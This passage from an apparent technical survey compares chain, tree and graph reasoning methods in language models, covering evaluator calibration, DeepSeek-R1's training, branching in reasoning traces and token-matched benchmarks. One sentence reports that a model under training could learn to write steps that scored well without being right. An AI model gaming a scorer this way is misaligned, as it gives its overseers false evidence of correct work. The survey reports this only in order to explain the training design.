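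The test also has to use the final prompt. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models detected 31% of missing steps when asked a general question about whether a chain was sound. A prompt that listed types of error raised this to 79%, and both prompts led models to wrongly flag 20% of sound chains. With a prompt aimed at missing steps, models detected 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains.

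If the evaluator gives a score, the cut-off should be chosen using different examples from those in the final test. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) set cut-offs using 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university maths competition, aiming to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions. One evaluator took 16 votes on each whole solution. Its cut-off was so high that it rejected none of the test solutions, 58 of which were wrong. The other named specific errors and took 16 votes on each. It caught 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones.

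*E-valuator* (2025) shows that even a well-calibrated score still needs this step. If the scores are calibrated, 0.5% of the steps scored 0.005 are right. Suppose 9,000 steps get that score and another 1,000 score 0.1. The first group contains 45 right steps and the second 100. Rejecting everything below 0.01 would discard 45 of the 145 right steps, or 31%, even though that threshold seems cautious.

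Confirming that an evaluator has a low error rate takes many labeled steps. If it accepts none of 50 wrong steps, its true false-accept rate could still be about 6%, and ruling out a rate above 2% takes about 150 wrong steps with no false accepts. The formula for accepted candidates combines the measured rates with the share of candidates expected to be right in real use. With τ at 0.9 and f at 0.2, 82% of accepted candidates are right if half of all candidates are right, but only 33% if one in ten is. A test set split evenly between right and wrong steps will therefore make an evaluator look much better than it will be on hard problems, where few candidates are right.

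## Leaving the structure to the model: reasoning models that branch on their own

The trees and graphs described so far need a person to plan when the work branches and an evaluator to judge which branches to keep. A reasoning model can do both jobs inside one long text, where it can write out an approach, drop it and start another before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

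### Training on answers alone

DeepSeek began with an experimental version called R1-Zero. It used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that outputs that earn a reward become more likely. One round works like this:

1. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question or a coding task with tests.
2. It writes 16 separate replies, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
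3. The program rewards each reply for a correct answer, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in their marked places.
4. The training software works out how far each reward r is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations.
5. It makes the above-average replies more likely and the others less likely.

The score in step 4 is

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

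If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Training scores only the final answer, so it reinforces the whole text of a reply that gets the answer right, even if the reply followed a dead end and started again. This favours any habit that leads to more right answers, such as double-checking.

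R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its replies became much longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them. In one example, the model had to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, got a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait", and went back to the original equation. The new attempt comes after the fourth-degree equation in the text but depends only on the original equation, so the graph of thoughts forks at the original equation. A later sentence that compares the results of two attempts would merge the branches.

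R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without this training. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, the difference was much smaller, with R1 at 30.1% and V3 at 24.9%.

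Voting over ordinary chains doesn't produce the same effect. A vote over 64 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek argues that this is because separate samples can't build on or correct one another. But voting still raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%, so a model that restarts within one text can still get stuck on a wrong approach.

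The method also needs a capable model to start from. When DeepSeek tried it on smaller models, their replies got longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. DeepSeek had more success training small models on 800,000 examples produced with R1, a process called distillation. Many of the studies below use these distilled models because anyone can download them and read their full reasoning.

### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search and step scorers

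DeepSeek also tried training its models with step scorers and with Monte Carlo tree search. For the step scorers, steps were hard to define in general reasoning and hard to judge as right or wrong, because labels from models were unreliable and people couldn't label enough steps by hand. The model being trained could also learn to write steps that scored well without being right. Retraining the scorer to prevent this took more computation and complicated the process.

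For the tree search, DeepSeek had the model divide its reasoning into marked steps. A trained scorer guided the search for answers, and the results were used to train both the model and the scorer before the next search. AlphaGo had improved at Go through a similar loop. But the number of possible texts grows far faster than the number of positions in a board game, so DeepSeek limited how many continuations each node could have. The search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also couldn't train the scorer, which guided every step, well enough for the model to keep improving.

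These problems apply to large-scale training. DeepSeek still found step scorers useful for ranking finished answers, and says tree search can raise accuracy at answering time if a good scorer already exists. It reports no numbers for the failed attempts and warns that these failures don't prove the methods can't work.

### Recovering the graph from the text

Researchers have looked for structure in these long texts using several methods, which measure different things. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a graph from the model's internal activity. They treated each line of reasoning as a step, averaged the numbers the network computed while processing it, and grouped the steps from a whole dataset into 200 clusters. Each cluster became a node, and edges followed the order in which the model visited the nodes. A return to an earlier node counted as a cycle.

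A distilled model with 32 billion parameters produced about five cycles per problem, many more than its base model. Its graphs also had a larger diameter, which is the distance between the two nodes furthest apart. But each node is a cluster of similar steps, such as multiplications, additions or sentences with "wait", so a solution that multiplies, adds and multiplies again has a cycle even if the model never reconsiders anything. More cycles also didn't always mean better reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model had cycles in every graph but was less accurate than the larger one, and some of its repetition came from switching between languages.

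Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, built graphs from the argument itself. They collected 16 solutions per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 competition maths problems and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each solution into a diagram and marked the steps on branches that the model had abandoned. Their main measure was

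failed-step fraction = abandoned steps / all steps.

A branch counts as "failed" if the model abandoned it, even if its steps were correct. A solution with no failed branches can still end in a wrong answer.

Hard questions produce both more restarts and more errors, so a simple correlation between them could be misleading. Feng and colleagues therefore compared solutions to the same question. In all ten models, on both maths and science, solutions with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often right. Shorter solutions were also more often right in most models, but less consistently.

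This does not necessarily contradict the finding that better models produce more cycles, because Minegishi and colleagues compared different models, whereas Feng and colleagues compared several solutions from the same model. The ability to restart may make a model better overall, even though restarting on a particular question is a sign that the model is having trouble with it.

The timing of backtracking may also matter. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 solutions to AIME problems by the small model Qwen3-8B. It found that an isolated early correction was often compatible with a right answer, while wrong solutions more often had clusters of backtracking near the end. The pattern also depends on the task. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports that, for some models, solutions with more steps were more often right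 on hard coding problems.

In the newest of these studies, *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) had a small language model label how each step depended on earlier ones. They then trained a separate network to predict from the resulting graph alone, without the text, whether the final answer was right. On GPQA, its predictions were correct 65 to 70% of the time for three open models, compared with 58 to 66% for predictions based on length. Early planning steps mattered most when the network correctly predicted that an answer was right, while steps that drew on many earlier ones mattered more when it correctly predicted that an answer was wrong. Banfi and colleagues say this doesn't show that those steps caused the errors.

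The graph was almost useless for finding false steps. A network trained for that purpose recognised only 7.9% of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had labelled as hallucinated, a label that included calculation errors as well as unsupported claims. It recognised 66.5% of redundant steps. This makes sense because redundancy depends on how a step relates to other steps, while a false claim can occupy the same place in a graph as a true one, so a tidy structure is little evidence that the claims in it are true.

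Much of the text also seems unnecessary. Banfi and colleagues estimate that a more direct route through the same graph would remove 49% of the steps on average, while useful checking and exploration accounted for only 6.6%. Human annotators in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) judged a larger share of the reasoning useful, 73%, but also found that few of the models' attempts to check themselves were effective.

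### Whether abandoned branches cause errors

Feng and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether abandoned steps cause wrong answers. In the first, they sampled 64 solutions per question and returned the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps. On AIME 2025, this was 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than picking a solution at random. They call this causal evidence, but the method only chooses among finished solutions, so it would work just as well if abandoned branches were only a symptom of some other problem. They also compared it with selection by length or amount of reviewing, but not with a majority vote.

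The second experiment did change the reasoning. The researchers took 80 wrong maths solutions from R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and cut each one off at the end of an abandoned branch. The model then continued each solution eight times with the branch left in, eight times with it deleted, and eight times with a short summary in its place.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
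|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% right | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so text the model had already rejected was still affecting what it wrote next. Replacing the branch with a summary kept most of the benefit in three of the four cases.

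The experiment used only solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how deleting branches would affect solutions that were going well, where a ruled-out option might be useful. It also didn't test deleting an equally long passage that contained no abandoned branch. In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) had a small distilled model continue from the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of its own wrong solutions, and the longer the opening, the less often it recovered. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from removing text of any kind from a solution that is going wrong.

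Training on failed branches can help a model learn when to turn back. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a model had to find its way through a hidden graph and back out of dead ends. Training only on successful paths gave a success rate of 3.8%. Adding failed branches that a program had checked raised it to 76.5%.

### Threads that split and rejoin

In a single text, a restart has to wait for the previous attempt to finish, and every attempt uses up space in the same context. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a model to split its work into threads that run at the same time. They tested it on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target can be any number. With 22, 26, 31 and 53 and a target of 27, a run could go like this:

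1. The main thread considers the numbers and writes a "spawn" command with a separate message for each new thread. One message says to start from 53 − 26 = 27, and the other from 53 − 31 = 22.
2. Each new thread receives only its own message. The threads run at the same time, and neither can read the other's work.
3. The first thread finds no solution. The second divides 22 by 22 to get 1, then adds 26 to reach 27.
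4. Each thread ends with a "join" command, which returns a short message. The second returns its solution, and the first reports no solution and leaves out its failed attempts.
5. The main thread continues from its own earlier text and the returned messages.

Unlike a hand-built tree, this method lets the model choose when to split and what to pass to each thread. Abandoned attempts also stay out of the main thread's context, which avoids the problem that Feng and colleagues found.

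The model learned the commands from 500,000 examples that an ordinary search program generated, and then went through reinforcement learning. With at most 4,096 tokens of context per thread, it solved 83.4% of the puzzles, while a similar model using a single thread solved 60.0%. However, the multi-threaded model could use more tokens in total. With about 20,000 tokens for each method, it solved 80.1%, and a vote over single-thread searches solved 66.6%. Below about 4,000 tokens, the multi-threaded model did worse because managing the threads used up part of the budget.

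Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4% by teaching the model to open more threads. When the researchers made the model use ten threads, accuracy was 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after it. The model had only 228 million parameters and was trained only on Countdown, so the results provide little evidence about factual questions.

ParaThinker applies a simpler form of the idea to general models. Wen and colleagues trained two distilled models to write up to eight complete lines of reasoning separately, each starting with a different marker to encourage variety. The model then reads all of them and writes one answer. On competition maths, eight lines raised average accuracy by 12.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.5 points for the 7-billion one, and took only 7.1% longer than one. A majority vote would have given most of that gain without the special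 training, since ParaThinker beat it by only 4.3 and 2.0 points. The merging step could matter more for proofs or long programs, where software can't count matching answers, but the tests covered only problems with short answers.

### Merging answers again and again

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, repeat the merging step without retraining the model:

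1. Generate N separate solutions.
2. Draw N random groups of K solutions each.
3. Have the model read each group and write one improved solution, which gives N new solutions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T generations, then pick one of the final solutions at random.

This is aggregation, as in a graph of thoughts, but without a separate evaluator. As it writes the new solution, the model has to recognise which parts of each earlier one are sound. A solution with a wrong answer can still contribute a correct step, which a vote would discard. If K is 1, the method becomes ordinary self-revision.

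With N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.3% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, up from 37.8% without merging. It also beat Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost. But the method generates roughly 160 replies per puzzle, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

Repeated merging also makes the solutions more alike. This helps if the shared parts are right, but like voting, it doesn't correct a false claim that most of the solutions share. Venkatraman and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes lowered a model's score with repeated merging, because it trained the model to solve problems but not to combine solutions. Adding merging tasks to the training fixed this.

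Google's interface gave the researchers only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so they merged the summaries instead. A summary can leave out abandoned branches, so outsiders can't reliably recover the graph from it. Most of the evidence on how reasoning models branch therefore comes from open models, many of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### When a hand-built controller still helps

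A controller is most useful when it adds something the model lacks, and the clearest example is a program that checks answers exactly. R1 was trained with such programs, but it doesn't have one when it answers a user unless someone connects it. How much a checker helps depends on how often the model finds a right answer without recognising it. On AIME 2024, at least one of R1's 64 attempts was right for 90.0% of the 30 problems, and voting reached 86.7%, so a perfect checker would have gained just one more problem. A checker should help more with code, where the right program may be rare among the attempts and voting is difficult because two correct programs seldom match word for word.

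A fixed plan also makes sense when people already know how to divide the task. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software development, which has an established order of design, coding, review and testing. The model doesn't have to plan the work, results vary less from run to run, and the plan can require a check that the model might skip. But the same plan applies to every input, including those it doesn't suit. As a compromise, people often set the main stages and let the model work out the details of each.

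Controllers can also save time by running independent parts in parallel, and can keep failed attempts out of later prompts. The experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that passing on a short summary of a failed attempt works better than passing on the full text.

Outside guidance can still improve small reasoning models. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) paused a model after each step and used two small trained scorers to choose the word that would open the next one, such as "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively". This raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 4.0 points and shortened the text by about 22%. However, the tests stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens, which gives shorter reasoning an advantage. With the search, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.1% on GPQA, whereas DeepSeek reports 49.1% for the same model on GPQA Diamond with no search and a higher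 token limit.

A controller is hardest to justify when it has a reasoning model propose steps, rate them itself and backtrack. The model has already learned in training to do all of this within its reply, and Lu and colleagues found almost no gain when such models checked their own finished answers. Each call may also trigger a new round of hidden reasoning, so a tree with 100 calls can use as many tokens as 100 full solutions. Unless the controller adds a checker, a document or a useful division of the work, the same tokens are probably better used to generate a few independent answers and take a vote.

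## Comparing chains, trees and graphs at equal cost

Most methods that add structure to a model's reasoning also make the model write more text. The extra text alone can raise accuracy, because it allows for more attempts and a vote. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) measured this effect on MATH-500 with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One chain scored 66.7% and used 540 tokens per question. Writing eight chains and having the model pick the best one scored 71.3% but used about 4,300 tokens. A majority vote that used the same number of tokens as the eight-chain method scored 73.7%.

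### A procedure for a fair test

A fair comparison has six steps:

1. Run every method on the same questions, with several models.
2. Count every token the models read and write, including scoring calls, discarded branches and hidden reasoning.
3. Generate a pool of separate chains for each question, and work out how accurate a vote is at each cost.
4. Compare each method with a vote that costs the same.
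5. Grade all the answers in the same way, after testing the grader on answers known to be right.
6. Report the uncertainty in each difference.

The voting baseline needs only one pool of chains per question. Mirzaei generated 16 chains for each question, repeatedly drew smaller sets from them, and recorded each set's majority answer and total tokens. This gives a curve of accuracy against tokens used. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, accuracy rises from 84.4% at 300 tokens to 89.0% at about 4,800. Another method is worth using only if it is more accurate than voting at the same number of tokens.

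The comparison should also count the tokens the model reads, because every call in a tree or graph repeats instructions and earlier thoughts. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for GPT-5.4 mini of $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written. Suppose a tree reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000 on one question. At those prices it costs 3.75 cents, 40% of it for reading. A chain that reads 200 tokens and writes 300 costs 0.15 cents, so the fair comparison is with a vote over 25 chains. Counting only the written tokens would give about 17 chains.

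Voting is a poor baseline when the token budget is too small for a chain to finish. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got only 18% of answers right when each chain had to stop at 256 tokens, so a vote over three such chains would help little. Voting also doesn't work for open-ended writing, which has no majority answer, so only weaker baselines remain, such as choosing one draft at random.

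It also helps to record how often a method's extra steps run. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model retries any answer it marks as wrong. The smallest model marked all 300 of its answers as right and never retried, so its Reflexion score was the score of a single chain.

### How far chance can move a score

For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

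margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

An accuracy of 90% measured on 300 questions has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.034, or about 3.4 percentage points either way. With 100 questions, the margin is 5.9 points.

The margin on a difference between two methods is larger if they answer separate sets of questions. At 90% accuracy and 300 questions each, it is about 4.8 points. When both methods answer the same questions, only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Let b be the number that only method A gets right, and c the number that only method B gets right. Then

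difference = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

If, out of 300 questions, only A gets 20 right and only B gets 10 right, A leads by 3.3 points with a margin of error of 3.6, so the lead could be chance. If those counts are 10 and 0, A has the same lead, but the margin is only 2.0. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a study publishes only total scores.

These margins account for the choice of questions, but not for variation between repeated runs on the same questions. Testing many methods also produces false winners. If seven methods have no real advantage and each has a 5% chance of appearing to have one, the chance that at least one will appear to is about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷, if the tests are independent).

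### What token-matched tests have found

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind, allowing each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. It tested several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On maths and commonsense questions, a vote over chains usually beat more elaborate methods, such as a debate between copies of the model. On HotpotQA, the vote only matched debate and Reflexion, and a vote over chains that each began with a plan did better.

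On the Game of 24, tree of thoughts with GPT-4 beat the vote by a wide margin even at equal cost, because the vote stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, the vote won. Tree of thoughts can therefore be the best or the worst choice for the same puzzle, depending on the model. With GPT-4, the tree solved 76% of the 100 games and cost $159.87 at 2023 prices. When GPT-3.5 scored the steps, the tree still solved 72% and the cost fell to $33.53, but choosing branches at random sharply reduced accuracy.

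That study used 100 questions per dataset and gave no margins of error. Mirzaei repeated the comparison without the tree, using 150 questions from each of two maths sets and three Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons at equal cost, no method was reliably better than a vote, and in ten the method was reliably worse. In all ten, the model was choosing among its own answers or rewriting them. Only two of the ten results held after a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons.

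Mirzaei weakened this result by stopping every reply at 1,024 tokens and marking unfinished answers wrong, which hurts a single answer more than a vote. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method finished, letting the 7B model choose among eight answers beat the vote by 2.7 points. But those questions are easier than average, so neither version of the test is clearly right.

*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) compared trees directly with repeated sampling. Each method could generate 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 tokens per problem, and a separate trained scorer picked the final answer. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42.7% with repeated sampling and 39.0% with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. Other existing tree searches did worse.

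The paper's own search averaged 43.4%. It multiplies the bonus for exploring new branches by the share of the budget left, so it explores widely at first and then concentrates on finishing promising solutions. On AIME problems it scored 8.7%, against 4.8% for repeated sampling, a difference of only about two problems in 60. The budget also excluded the scorer's tokens. A tree search sends unfinished steps to the scorer, while repeated sampling sends only finished answers, so a full count would probably favour sampling.

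A ranking at one budget may not hold at another. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that a standard tree search on GSM8K first stopped improving and then got worse as its budget grew, while a modified version kept improving. Lakshmanan, You and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, therefore call for a standard way to report computation.

The length of the baseline chains also matters. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested two models distilled from R1 and found that, at similar token budgets, skipping the long reasoning and sampling more answers worked better as the number of samples grew. Some evidence also supports merging. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), simple set-ups stopped improving at a level that more sophisticated strategies could exceed, and a strategy based on summaries did best overall, though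 the study covered few models and datasets.

### Network of Thought

Few studies have run a chain, a tree and a graph on the same questions. Huang (2026), in *Reasoning Topology Matters*, did so to test a new graph method called Network of Thought. It works as follows:

1. The model turns the question into a graph of facts, subgoals, constraints and a conclusion, and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1.
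2. The controller picks an unresolved thought, favouring those with low confidence, those that other thoughts depend on, and those involved in a contradiction.
3. The model works on that thought, updates its confidence, and may add new thoughts and links.
4. The controller repeats this until the model's confidence in the conclusion passes 0.8, progress stalls, or it has taken 20 steps.
5. The controller traces the path back from the conclusion, and the model writes a final answer from it.

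The model tended to assign its first graph nearly full confidence, which would have ended the search immediately. Huang therefore capped the starting confidences at 0.5 and required at least three rounds. The search still stops based on the model's own confidence, so this method has the same weakness as other forms of self-evaluation.

The chain took one call per question. The tree had three branches and three levels, and took 29 calls. The graph took between 3 and 22, with an average of 12. The average tokens per question with GPT-4o-mini were:

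| Task | Questions | Chain | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 200 | 490 | 6,347 | 7,748 |
| Game of 24 | 100 | 1,161 | 6,352 | 16,004 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from two documents) | 300 | 1,537 | 44,298 | 15,254 |
| ProofWriter (deduction from given rules) | 300 | 562 | 9,043 | 27,096 |

Huang counted tokens but did not compare the methods at equal token use. On HotpotQA, the graph used about ten times as many tokens as a single chain and the tree used 29 times as many, but the study did not test voting over ten or 29 chains.

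### How the grading changed the ranking

Huang graded answers in two ways. Exact matching compares the model's answer with the answer key after tidying up the text. If the key has "1986" and the model writes "It opened in 1986", exact matching marks the answer wrong. Huang then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the answers that failed exact matching meant the same as the key, so this second step could raise a score but not lower it.

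The main results table gives exact-match scores for the chain and the tree, but both kinds of score for the graph. On HotpotQA, this puts the graph's judged score of 91.0% next to the chain's exact-match score of 86.3%, so the graph seems to lead by 4.7 points. The judged scores for the other two methods appear in the text of the paper:

| Method on HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini | Exact match | Same judge for all | Tokens per question |
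|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 86.3% | 95.7% | 1,537 |
| Graph | 73.3% | 91.0% | 15,254 |
| Tree | 72.3% | 88.0% | 44,298 |

The chain led under both grading methods, beating the graph by 4.7 points under the judge, and used about a tenth of the graph's tokens. Exact matching lowered the graph's score the most, probably because of how its answers were worded. The graph's final prompt included an instruction to give "the complete answer without abbreviation or truncation", which encourages longer replies.

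Assuming the scores are independent, the chain's lead over the graph has a margin of error of about 4.0 points, so the lead is probably real. The graph's three-point lead over the tree has a margin of error of 4.9 points and could easily be chance. In a separate test of the controller, the graph with its standard settings scored 88.0%, the same as the tree. Picking the next thought at random scored 88.7%, so the rule for choosing thoughts made no visible difference on this task.

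### Mixed results on other tasks and models

Huang repeated the tests with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open models of about 70 billion parameters. The paper gives no judged scores for the chain and tree on these models. The fairest comparison therefore uses exact matching throughout, which for the Game of 24 means checking the expression with a program:

| Task | Model | Chain | Graph | Tree |
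|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini | 89.5% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| | Llama | 91.0% | 91.5% | 76.5% |
| | Qwen | 82.0% | 91.5% | 63.5% |
| Game of 24 | GPT-4o-mini | 58.0% | 75.0% | 11.0% |
| | Llama | 48.0% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| | Qwen | 48.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| | Llama | 68.0% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| | Qwen | 72.3% | 77.3% | 73.7% |
| ProofWriter | GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 49.0% | 51.7% |
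| | Llama | 79.7% | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| | Qwen | 76.3% | 65.0% | 70.7% |

In ProofWriter, the model must label a statement true, false or unknown. The chain won clearly with Llama and by a smaller margin with Qwen, although the task was expected to suit a graph because a conclusion can depend on many facts and rules. The chain did worst with GPT-4o-mini, but none of the three structures got much above 50% with that model. On 70% of the questions, the graph reached its limit of 20 steps without settling on a conclusion.

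The graph's best result on GSM8K, a 9.5-point lead over the chain with Qwen, may be partly due to a weak baseline. Huang's chain scored only 82.0% with a 72-billion-parameter model, while Mirzaei got 90.1% from single chains with a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. The two studies used different questions and prompts, but a gap that large suggests that Huang's chain prompt lowered accuracy or that the grading marked correct answers wrong.

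On HotpotQA, the graph leads the chain by about five points with both larger models, but the margin of error on each lead is about seven points, and Huang ran each test with only one random seed. All three models date from 2024 and lack built-in reasoning, so these results don't show which structure suits a current reasoning model.

### The tree's 11% on the Game of 24

In Huang's test, the tree solved 11% of the Game of 24 puzzles with GPT-4o-mini, while Yao's original tree solved 74% with GPT-4. The tests differed in the model, the size of the tree and the form of the answer. Huang's first grader checked only whether the reply evaluated to 24, so it accepted a reply of just "24". The 11% is the score after Huang fixed this. The tree may have failed some puzzles because, unlike Yao's, it had no final step that wrote out the full expression.

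One of the paper's examples, with the numbers 2, 8, 9 and 13, shows how much the final step can matter. The tree's answer was "24". The chain's answer was (8 × 2) + (13 − 9), which equals 20, although the paper describes all three answers as correct. The graph's answer, (13 − 9) × (8 − 2), is valid but doesn't follow from its recorded thoughts. Those were 8 + 2 = 10, then 10 + 9 = 19, then 19 and 13 combined to get 6, and finally "combine 6 and 24 to get 24".

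The solution must have come from the graph's last call, whose prompt included instructions to use all four numbers, reach exactly 24 and verify the expression. Some of the graph's lead on this puzzle may therefore come from a good final prompt. Testing this would require giving the chain and the tree the same final call.

The judge was also a bad fit for this task, because a program can check the answers exactly and a model's opinion can only add errors. The judge raised the graph's score from 75% to 86% by accepting answers that the program had rejected. The answer key contained only the number 24, so the judge may have reopened the same loophole.

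### When planning and checking pay for themselves

Nolasque and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, at 14 budgets on 1,000 questions that require calculations from the text and tables of financial reports. In these budgets, they counted each token the model read as about a sixth of a token it wrote, in line with the model's prices.

The simpler system searches the report once and writes one answer. The structured system first uses a call to plan its searches. It then retrieves the evidence, writes a candidate answer and passes it to a rule-based checker. The checker confirms that the cited evidence exists, that the numbers come from it, and that the arithmetic, units and dates are consistent. It has no access to the correct answer. At larger budgets, the structured system can write up to nine candidates and attempt up to five repairs.

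| Budget, in output-equivalent tokens | One answer | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 250 and 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At 1,000 tokens, the planning call used so much of the budget that the structured system almost never produced an answer. At 1,500 it could finish, and it led the simpler system by 3 to 5 points at that budget and above. The lead at 1,500 was 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The structured system got 78 questions right that the simpler one got wrong, and the simpler one got 44 right that the structured one got wrong.

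This experiment tests structure and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The checker probably didn't cause the lead at 1,500 tokens, because that budget allowed only one candidate and no repairs. Rejecting a wrong answer doesn't raise accuracy if there is no other answer to return. The planned search is a likelier cause. At larger budgets, better searches, extra candidates and repairs could all have helped.

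The comparison also leaves out voting, in which a system writes many answers and returns the most common one. The simpler system could write only one answer of at most 256 tokens, however large its budget, and could use the rest only to read more of the report. A budget of 42,000 tokens would have been enough for a vote. The results therefore show that the structured system used a large budget better than a system limited to one answer, but not that it would beat voting.

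### Which structure suits which task

Yang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that it was still unclear which structure works best for a given input. Newer evidence supports some preferences among them, though most of it comes from small or older models.

| Task | Structure the evidence favours | Basis and main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maths with a short answer | One chain if it is usually right, otherwise a vote | Wang, Jain and colleagues and Mirzaei; a budget-aware tree with a trained scorer did slightly better for Miyamoto and colleagues |
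| Combining facts from supplied documents | One chain | Huang, with one judge for all methods; only GPT-4o-mini, and no vote |
| Deduction from given rules | One chain with a capable model | Huang, on both larger models; a graph with a verifier helped GPT-3.5 in the Cumulative Reasoning tests |
| Puzzles where an early mistake is fatal and partial answers are easy to judge | A tree, if the model proposes good steps | Wang, Jain and colleagues, with GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5; Huang found no consistent winner |
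| Long tasks that split into separate parts | A graph that splits and merges | The sorting tests by Besta and colleagues, which Fricke and colleagues reran in a separate study; no vote at equal cost, and ordinary code sorts perfectly |
| Calculations from long financial reports | One answer on a very small budget, planning and checking on a larger one | Nolasque and colleagues; one model and no vote |
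| Open-ended writing | No clear winner | Yao's tree beat a chain in a blind comparison, but simple revision earned a similar score from GPT-4 |

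## Why reasoning from the model's memory alone can invent facts

In most of the tests so far, the prompt supplied the facts or the task needed only calculation. But when a user asks for the birthday of a little-known person, a model without documents or search has to answer from its weights. One argument is that chains, trees and graphs can't make such answers reliable, because they give the model no new information.

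### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that a model's weights hold an incomplete record of the world. Li and colleagues write D for the set of all true factual statements and X for the part of D that appears in the training data. Some facts never appear in any document, and others date from after training. Models also fail to retain some of what they train on.

The second premise is that a controller adds no information if all it does is call the model. Write θ for the weights, x for the prompt and r for the random bits that the software uses to pick tokens. However the controller branches, scores and merges thoughts, its final answer is

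y = F(θ, x, r),

where F is the controller's fixed procedure. Replacing a chain with a graph changes F but adds nothing to θ or x. (A controller's code could contain facts of its own, but ordinary controllers contain only rules for when to branch, score and stop.)

So if θ and x carry no information about someone's birthday, y carries none either. If all dates are equally likely, any single answer has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A tree could propose all 365 dates, including the right one, but the model would have no basis for choosing it.

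Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) take a similar view in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a group of models working together as a single model with the same limits. They exempt systems that consult a database, because the database supplies information the model did not get from training.

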